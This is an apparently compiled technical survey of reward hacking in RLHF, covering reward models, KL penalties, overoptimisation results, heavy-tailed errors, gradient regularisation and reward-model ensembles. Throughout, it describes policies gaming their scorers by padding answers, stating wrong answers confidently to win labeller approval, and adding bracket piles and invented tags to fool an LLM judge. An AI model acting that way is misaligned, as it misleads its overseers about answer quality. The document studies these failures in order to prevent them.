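# Preventing reward hacking in RLHF: expert labellers, automated verifiers, held-out quality tests and the limits of penalties

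## How a model learns to please its scorer instead of doing the task

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it where they can recognise a good answer but cannot write down a formula for one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) traces it to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011. Part of its appeal was safety, because hand-written reward functions tend to have loopholes. In one well-known case, a simulated racing boat spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. Researchers hoped that human judgement would leave fewer loopholes, though the survey notes that they still dispute how far it does. The language model usually trains on a cheaper stand-in for human judgement,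 and it can raise the stand-in's score without giving better answers.

### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text and imitate answers written by people. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The reference policy is the model as it was before reinforcement learning began.

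Developers first sample two or more answers to the same prompt and ask labellers, people paid to judge answers, to pick the best. They ask for comparisons because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used this method on summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and released 64,832 comparisons.

The next step is to fit a reward model, a model that predicts how labellers would judge an answer they have not seen. Developers usually take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. The standard link between these numbers and the labellers' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, here as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give it:

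$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \quad \sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$$

If two answers have equal scores, a labeller is equally likely to prefer either. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Fitting adjusts the model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

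The next stage is reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation, makes answers with better-than-expected scores more probable. This repeats over many answers, usually with a deduction, called the KL penalty, for drifting from the reference policy. No labeller looks at the answers during this stage. Even the comparisons for the summarisation project took thousands of labeller hours, and judging every sampled answer would take far more.

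The method works. In that project, labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. Because the method is useful, researchers try to fix reward hacking instead of abandoning the method.

### True quality, approval and training reward

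*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three easily confused quantities. True quality is what the developer wants from an answer, such as a correct solution or a program that runs properly. Measuring it typically takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive at scale. Approval is what individual labellers accept with the limited time and attention they ordinarily have. The training reward is the score the reward model assigns, and it reflects the labellers' weaknesses, which also affect approval, as well as the reward model's own.

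So there are two gaps, and a policy can exploit either.

The gap between training reward and labellers' approval is the easier one to see. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to varying degrees against an early version of their reward model, then asked labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, labellers' preference fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions. One heavily trained policy summarised a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended in a profane plea for help. Any labeller could tell that this was bad, but during training the reward model scored the policy's summaries without labellers checking them.

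A reward model can look accurate and still have this weakness. The project's later 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers on 66.5% of comparisons between news summaries, almost as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). But it was biased towards longer summaries. When people edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. Liu and colleagues explain that average accuracy gives little protection because training moves the policy towards the highest-scoring answers it can find. These include answers that were rare or absent in the labellers' comparisons, and their scores may be badly wrong. Newer reward models still have the weakness. *HARVE* (2026), which presents a method for editing reward models, also tests eight open-source ones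 and reports severe failures in particular categories of reward hacking.

The gap between labellers' approval and true quality is harder to notice because the labellers themselves are making the mistake. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that only appeared to grasp a ball because the robot had placed itself between the ball and the camera. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites the same hand as an example of labellers choosing what merely looks right, and treats this as a source of failure separate from the reward model's errors. Even a perfect reward model would not help, because it would predict the labellers' verdicts exactly, including their mistakes, and the policy would train on those mistakes.

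In some training, a verifier assigns the reward instead of labellers. A verifier is an automatic check, such as a set of software tests. This leaves a single gap, between the outputs that pass the check and the outputs the developer wants.

### What counts as reward hacking

The proxy reward is the score the policy is trained to raise, whether it comes from a reward model or a verifier. Reward hacking means raising that score in ways that do not improve true quality. "Specification gaming" and "reward gaming" mean the same or nearly the same thing.

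Definitions of reward hacking differ on how bad the outcome has to be. Skalse and colleagues, who gave the first formal definition, call a proxy hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from true quality. Suppose a robot should clean three rooms of equal value. A reward for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is safe by this test, because no set of rooms that earns a higher reward is worth less to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0, though the owner values the two rooms twice as much. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies as true quality does or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Practically every usable proxy fails that test,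 but failing it shows only that hacking is possible, not that training would lead to it.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) find this definition too strict and define hacking relative to a base policy, which in RLHF is the model before reinforcement learning. A proxy must correlate with true quality over the base policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising that proxy makes true quality lower than it was under the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies, such as the exact negative of what the designer wants, while the threshold excludes results that are mediocre but no worse than the base policy's.

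That threshold also excludes an important case in RLHF, where approval rises but correctness stays the same. Wen and colleagues count this as reward hacking, and their usage seems better for judging remedies, because a developer whose training has only made a model's errors more persuasive has a problem even if the number of errors is unchanged.

Overoptimisation, a narrower term than reward hacking, is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. To measure it cheaply, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As policies were trained against the smaller models, the gold score first rose and then fell. This is a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Reward hacking can begin well before the gold score falls. If a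 policy learns both to give better answers and to pad them, its proxy reward and true quality will both rise for a while, and the real improvement will hide the padding.

Random label noise is a different problem. Labellers misread and misclick, but if their slips have nothing to do with the content of the answers, the policy has no pattern to learn from them. Suppose that some noise survives in the reward model's scores anyway. For a score equal to true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that the expected gain in true quality is the gain in score times

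$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If real quality and the reward model's scoring error have equal variance, selecting answers that score two points above average yields one point of real quality. The other point is error, but selecting for higher scores never lowers quality. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" did observe a fall in quality, and suggests that it comes mainly from errors that appear once the policy writes answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better among those the labellers compared, so the reward model favours length without limit, and the policy can keep making its answers longer.

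A model that gives a wrong answer because it does not know the right one is not reward hacking, unless training has taught it to earn reward for wrong answers.

### An example with numbers

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and labellers approve 90% of these. Another 10% of its answers are wrong but confident, and labellers approve 60% of these. The remaining 40% are wrong and plainly worded, and labellers approve only 20% of these. Suppose also that the reward model predicts approval perfectly, so the only gap is between approval and correctness. Training then makes every wrong answer confident and changes nothing else.

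| Kind of answer | Labellers approve | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong, confident | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Wrong, plain | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| **Overall approval** | | **59%** | **75%** |

Labellers approve 45 + 6 + 8 = 59% of answers before training and 45 + 30 = 75% afterwards, but only half the answers are correct both times. The share of wrong answers they accept rises from 28% to 60%, so the chance that an approved answer is correct falls from 76% to 60%.

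A correct answer is 70 percentage points more likely to be approved than a plain wrong one, while a confident wrong answer is only 40 points more likely. But when the model cannot solve a question, none of its sampled answers is correct and the confident ones score highest. The algorithm makes those answers more probable, so the model learns to present its wrong answers confidently.

Approval would also have reached 75% if training had instead turned plain wrong answers into correct ones, and correctness would have been about 73%. A developer who sees only the approval figure cannot tell which of the two happened.

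### Where the remedies act

Each remedy acts at a different point in this process. Penalties act on the reinforcement learning and limit how far the policy moves. If a penalty stopped the change in the example halfway, with 20 of the 40 plain wrong answers turned confident, approval would reach 67% instead of 75%, but correctness would still be 50%. A penalty on movement also does not distinguish moves towards confident errors from moves towards correct answers, so it can hold back both.

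Better labellers change what the training rewards. If they checked the substance and approved only 20% of confident wrong answers, the same rate as for plainly worded ones, approval would be 55% both before and after training. Sounding confident would no longer raise approval, so the policy could gain only by being right or by finding other ways to get wrong answers past these labellers. Verifiers also change the reward. A perfect verifier would reward exactly the 50% of answers that are correct, but real verifiers make mistakes.

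A held-out measure is a test of quality that plays no part in the training reward or in choosing what to train on. It detects reward hacking but does not prevent it, as penalties, better labellers and verifiers can, because it changes neither the policy nor the reward. In the example, an expert check on a sample of answers would give 50% both before and after training, even though the approval figure had risen by 16 points. The check has to be independent of the labellers' weaknesses as well as of the training data, since fresh judgements from the same hurried labellers would give the same 75%. Testing the reward model on comparisons it has not seen is not enough either, because in this example it predicts the labellers perfectly and would pass.

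## What a stricter KL penalty can and cannot do

The KL penalty takes its name from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy. For a prompt x the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π(y | x) is the policy's probability of writing answer y and π_ref(y | x) is the reference policy's. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the policy writes an answer ten times as often as the reference policy did, that answer contributes log 10, or about 2.3 nats, weighted by how often the policy now writes it.

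KL divergence treats gains and losses of probability very differently. If a policy drops the worse half of the reference policy's answers and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is only log 2, or about 0.7 nats. Five nats are enough to keep only the best 0.7% of answers. But the divergence is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an answer that has zero probability under the reference policy.

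Training with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus the divergence times a strength β:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A stricter penalty means a larger β.

### The best policy under a penalty

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, take as their starting point:

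$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerators over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π*. The policy cannot affect the first term, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

The ideal result of training is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled, where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. A reward one point higher multiplies an answer's odds relative to another answer by 1.6 when β is 2, by 2.7 when β is 1, and by 7.4 when β is 0.5.

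Suppose the reference policy answers some prompt with an ordinary answer with probability 0.899, a good answer with probability 0.1 and a hack with probability 0.001. The reward model gives them 0, 2 and 5 points. The hack is worth nothing, so all 5 of its points are error.

| Penalty strength β | Ordinary | Good | Hack | Average reward | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0 |
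| 2 | 76% | 23% | 1% | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 50% | 41% | 8% | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 19% | 78% | 4.3 | 5.2 |

Raising β from 0.5 to 1 removes most of the hacks and more than doubles the share of good answers. Raising it further to 2 removes most of the remaining hacks, but also almost half of the good answers. The share of good answers peaks at 46% when β is about 0.78, where 21% of answers are hacks. The average reward can't be used to find this peak, because it keeps rising as the penalty weakens.

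The reference policy gives 100 good answers for every hack. Any training lowers this ratio, because the hack has the higher reward. The ratio is 22 to 1 at β = 2 and 5 to 1 at β = 1, and at β = 0.5 there are four hacks for every good answer. A stricter penalty brings the ratio back towards 100 to 1 but can never raise it above that.

### What the 2022 experiments measured

The best-known measurements of how quality changes with KL divergence are now four years old and used models from the GPT-3 series. In place of labellers, Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. They put 10% of the comparisons into a test set and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.

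They optimised against the proxies by reinforcement learning and also by best-of-n sampling, which changes no model. In best-of-n sampling, the reference policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The divergence of the chosen answers from the reference policy has a simple formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Ten answers give 1.4 nats, a thousand give 5.9, and 60,000 give 10.0. Even a huge search therefore counts as a modest move.

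With d for the square root of the divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, the gold scores followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants differ between methods and between proxies. The gold score rises, peaks and falls on both curves. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several, so a good fit to the original data is weak evidence for them. The best-of-n formula has stronger support, because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is unreliable near d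 = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b in both curves, so quality declined more slowly. A larger policy made little difference, and policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty coefficient, β, to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs. To test the penalty, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size at several penalty strengths. Penalised policies had higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones at the same divergence, but their gold scores were no better. The gold score depended only on the divergence. A stricter penalty made the policy settle at a divergence that an unpenalised policy passed through, so the developer could have reached the same gold score by stopping the unpenalised run there.

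Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the training settings a developer picks by hand, which they mostly left at their defaults. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, also discourages large steps away from a recent version of the policy. This built-in restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty did, and they could not explain why.

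The same experiments give a reason to distrust any fixed limit on divergence, because the same amount of divergence is not equivalent across optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score. A policy can increase divergence by changing its wording in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

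### If the error were only noise

The previous section gave Gao and colleagues' formula for how much of a gain in score is real when the reward equals true quality plus independent noise. They call the shortfall regressional Goodhart. The formula assumes normal distributions, but it also holds approximately for other noise confined to a narrow range.

Combining this formula with the optimum above shows what a penalty would do in such a world. Suppose that scores under the reference policy have variance s². Multiplying probabilities by exp(r/β) then raises the average score by s²/β and moves the policy s²/2β² nats. Eliminating β gives

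$$\text{gain in score} = s\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

and the gain in quality is a fixed fraction of that. If quality and noise each have a variance of 1, a move of 2 nats raises the score by 2.8 points and quality by 1.4. A move of 8 nats raises them by 5.7 and 2.8. Quality never turns down, and a stricter penalty only gives up improvement.

The measured gold scores did start to fall. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers, which they think the constant b mainly measures. On that reading, their curve implies that refitting the reward model on fresh comparisons as the policy moves would help. Splitting the same distance d into k rounds would add b·d·log k to the final gold score, but would not recover anything lost to noise. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

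### Rare but enormous errors

The noise calculation depends on very large errors being extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses the case where they are less rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while incomes and stock-market returns are usually thought to be heavy-tailed.

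Their main theorem is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The proof builds such a policy by making extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a score above t under the reference policy is 1/t³. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average reward and produces a divergence of about 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a score above 100,000 to 0.01% also adds at least 10 points, but the divergence is only about 0.0024 nats. With a light tail such as e^(−t), either change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats, so using more extreme scores would not reduce it.

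If true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy must have nearly the same average quality, so its extra reward comes from error. A stricter penalty does not solve this, because there is always another such policy with even less divergence. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and whether training finds one depends on how training proceeds. Capping the reward rules the problem out, but it can do damage when real value is heavy-tailed, as with a trading program's profits.

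They also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 random strings, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous. They then searched directly for text that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring string they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are evidence against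 the catastrophic case for those two models, but not proof, because a search can cover only a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't guarantee light-tailed errors.

If errors are light-tailed, the fall in quality in the 2022 experiments needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think that the independence assumption fails, because the answers with the largest errors also tend to be bad. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of average quality. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But an extremely high score is much more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a huge error than from a superb answer, so selecting for ever higher scores brings average quality back to where it started. Errors also depend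 on quality in the three-answer example, though more crudely, since the only error is on a worthless answer.

### How much divergence the data can support

A developer who accepts that some limit is necessary still has to choose it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tie the choice to M, the number of comparisons behind the reward model. They treat each possible answer as having a normally distributed true quality with standard deviation σ, and let p be the fraction of all answers that suit a given prompt. For any policy within K nats of the reference policy, they prove that

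$$\text{gain in quality} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The K part follows the same square-root law as in the noise calculation. The other part comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about answers that were not compared. The best of m normally distributed values lies about σ√(2 log m) above average, so this is the largest improvement the comparisons can help to find.

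The divergence limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. A lower limit wastes data, while a higher one lets the policy optimise for scores the data don't support. Doubling the data justifies raising the limit by only about 0.7 nats. As a result, the same penalty can be too strict for a reward model trained on many comparisons and too loose for one trained on few.

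Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They fitted each proxy's peak gold score against the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n sampling, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Returns to more data therefore diminish very quickly. The exact shape is less certain, because log M explained 99.0%, and the difference was statistically reliable only for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

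These tests used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of stored answers by exp(r/β), which imitates the ideal result of penalised training. Aouad and colleagues leave actual policy training and human labels to future work. The bound limits only how much quality can rise, so a developer who optimises too far cannot use it to predict how far quality will fall.

### Runs with and without the penalty

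The 2022 result suggested that a penalty has no advantage over stopping early. More recent training runs have had mixed results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared training small Qwen 2.5 models with a KL penalty, with no restraint, and with the paper's own alternative.

| Reward used in training | Policy size | Before | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
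|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Fixed rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

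The reward-model rows give win rates against reference answers to general instructions. The other rows give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

In training against reward models, the penalty beat using no restraint at every size, by 4 to 9 percentage points. Ackermann and colleagues stopped all of these runs early based on their training win rates and tuned each method's strength separately, so early stopping alone did not match the penalty here. That counts against treating the 2022 result as a general law. However, GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences for training the reward models and judged the final win rates, so anything it favoured other than quality would count as success.

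The mathematics runs do not share this weakness, since their final measure is correctness. With a small language model as judge, the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained without the penalty fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. The penalty prevented this collapse. Although the judge was given the correct answer, policies learned to raise its scores with piles of brackets and invented formatting tags. In the 0.5-billion-parameter run that Ackermann and colleagues plot, accuracy peaked early and then fell while the judge's score climbed, so stopping early might have prevented some of the loss in these runs.

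When a fixed rule checked the final answer and its format, the penalty did not help the larger policy and lowered the smaller one's score by 8 points. This fits the formula for the optimum, because a rule that compares a number with the known answer is about as accurate on unfamiliar answers as on familiar ones, so a policy has less to gain from staying close to the reference policy. According to Ackermann and colleagues, recent work with rule-based rewards has generally dropped the penalty. They cite the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilise training.

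Gradient regularisation does not limit how far the policy moves, but discourages it from settling where the reward is steep. The idea is that a hack often depends on a narrow trick, so a small change to the answer makes its score collapse, whereas a good answer stays good after small changes. Training maximises the average reward minus a multiple of the squared length of its gradient, which measures how sharply the reward changes as the policy's parameters change. In practice, the program nudges the parameters along the gradient, computes the gradient again and uses the difference between the two to apply the penalty. This adds little training time, because generating answers takes far longer than updating the policy.

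It did best in every row of the table. The theory supports it less firmly than the results do, because the proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed randomness, which text does not have, and covers only errors at steep peaks. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could steer a policy towards a broad region where the reward is wrong throughout. A steady bias towards confident or lengthy answers could create such a region.

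A related experiment by Ackermann and colleagues shows that the formula for the optimum doesn't fully predict the results of real training. The developer can periodically make the current policy the new reference, instead of measuring drift from the original model throughout. In theory, i rounds of this have the same optimum as a single run with the penalty weakened to β/i. On a summarisation task with a gold reward model as judge, a 1-billion-parameter policy won 62.2% of comparisons with a fixed reference and 78.1% with resets, and no weaker fixed penalty matched the resets. They attribute the difference to the long training in each round, which brought the policy to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate. However, one of the four models they tried did marginally worse with resets.

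### Does it help only partly?

The case for "only partly" starts from the premise that reward models are more reliable near the reference policy, so that staying close prevents some hacking. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an inequality that makes this precise. If h(y) is the size of the reward model's error on answer y, then for any positive λ

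$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big)$$

A small divergence therefore limits the average error if large errors are rare enough under the reference policy to keep the last term small. In the three-answer example with β = 1 and λ = 1, the inequality allows an average error of up to 0.80 points, and the actual error is 0.42. Kwa and colleagues' heavy tails make the last term infinite, so the inequality no longer sets a limit. Developers normally cannot compute this term anyway, because they would need to know the true quality of the answers. The condition that large errors are rare holds for gibberish and formatting tricks, which the reference policy seldom writes, and the collapse to 1.9% shows how much that can matter.

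Some hacks are already common near the reference policy, and a KL penalty cannot get rid of them there. Suppose the reference policy writes good answers 10% of the time and padded, worthless ones 10% of the time, and the reward model gives both 2 points. The two then stay equally common at every penalty strength β. The confident wrong answers in the previous section were also common at the start. They grew from 10% of all answers to 50% by displacing every plainly worded wrong answer, while correct answers stayed at 50%. Only the confident wrong answers contribute to the divergence, which is 0.5 × log 5, or about 0.8 nats. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, unpenalised policies were between 27 and 45 nats from their starting point when their quality peaked. A limit near that range would leave ample room for the policy to become more persuasive without becoming more correct.

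Rafailov and colleagues found evidence of this in answer length. They studied methods such as direct preference optimisation, which rearrange the formula for the optimum to express the reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant, then fit the policy to the labellers' comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters with three such methods and seven values of β. Win rates mostly rose and then fell as the penalty weakened, as in ordinary RLHF, although the largest policy showed almost no decline under one of the methods. An answer's length alone predicted its implied reward better in the policies held closest to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy kept this close relies on the simplest features that distinguish preferred answers. The length result is a correlation from a different kind of training, but it is the opposite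 of what one would expect if a strict penalty filtered out superficial changes first.

The last premise is that the penalty does not change the proxy reward. For this reason, Wang and colleagues object to methods that keep the policy near a reference. They argue that such methods suppress useful improvement and do not specify what the policy should maximise. The three-answer example supports their objection. With the reward model's mistake in place, the best possible penalty gives 46% good answers. If the hack scored 0 instead of 5, a weak penalty of β = 0.5 would give 86%, and a weaker one would give more.

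Some ways of using an unrepaired proxy work better than others, as the results with gradient regularisation show. Wang and colleagues' own method is another example. For each prompt, it trains the policy for the worst case among rewards close to the reward model's, meaning the one under which the policy would fall furthest short of the best available policy. In practice this adds a bonus to sampled answers, which is meant to protect high-scoring answers that the policy seldom writes. Divergence is used only to gauge how far to distrust the reward model. In tests with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, quality as judged by a separate reward model peaked 1.43 points above the start, compared with 1.27 for the standard algorithm. None of the runs had an explicit KL penalty, so they do not show whether the method would beat a well-chosen penalty.

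The theorem in its favour also assumes that the proxy ranks answers correctly and is wrong only about the size of the scores. In the three-answer example, the proxy ranks the hack first. Detecting that error takes information beyond the scores and the divergence, such as disagreement among several reward models, a known bias towards length, or a judgement from someone who can tell that the answer is worthless.

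## Penalties for doubtful, long or flagged answers

A targeted penalty lowers the reward only for answers that show signs of a particular fault, whereas a KL penalty lowers it for any departure from the reference model. Researchers have tried penalising answers that reward models disagree about, long answers, and answers that a monitor flags as cheating.

### Disagreement among reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same job. If they make different mistakes, an answer that one of them overrates should get lower scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores r₁ to r_k of k reward models:

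$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{lowest}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{variance}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

A larger λ makes disagreement count more heavily.

Suppose three reward models all give a good answer 2 points, but give a hack 5, 5 and −1. The hack averages 3, so ranking by the mean still puts it first. Ranking by the lowest score puts it last, at −1. The variance of its scores is 8, so the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 also lowers it to 3 − 0.5 × 8 = −1. But an excellent answer with scores of 6, 6 and 0 would drop to 0 under either rule and rank below the good one.

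Coste and colleagues tested these rules in Gao and colleagues' set-up, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same comparisons, but with different random seeds. In some tests, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, they saw no overoptimisation with the lowest score or the variance penalty, but they did see it with the mean when the labels were noisy.

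Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but preventing it also required a KL penalty of strength 0.01. Without an ensemble, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as strong, and the policy then improved much less.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar comparisons, reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate. But when two of them with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining scored one another's top answers too highly.

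Averaging reward models helped more when they were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. When the largest of these models picked summaries, with a still larger one as judge, a single model's picks beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for the average of five models that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% for the average of five pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores still fell in some runs, though least often with separately pretrained models.

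Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews variants that need less, such as putting several scoring layers on one shared model or averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that ensemble members that share most of their parameters will also share more of their errors.

The lowest score may also partly reflect arbitrary constants in the reward models' scores. Only differences between scores for the same prompt matter in training, so each model could add its own constant to all its scores for that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small term to reward model training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

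### Errors that every member shares

Write reward model i's score for an answer as

$$r_i = q + s + e_i$$

where q is true quality, s is the error common to all members and e_i is that member's own error. The variance across members depends only on the e_i, because q and s are the same for everyone. The lowest score is q + s plus the smallest e_i. Either way, the shared error stays in the reward in full.

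In the earlier example with independent noise, where quality and error each had a variance of 1, half of any gain in a single reward model's score was real. Averaging five reward models with unrelated errors cuts the error variance to 0.2, so 83% of the gain is real. If the models share half of their error variance, the real portion with five models is only 63%, and adding more models cannot raise it above 67%.

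Eisenstein and colleagues found hacks of this kind by examining how answers changed during training. When they trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the labellers' data were lists. When they trained for summary quality, summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. Labellers had preferred summaries that were only slightly longer.

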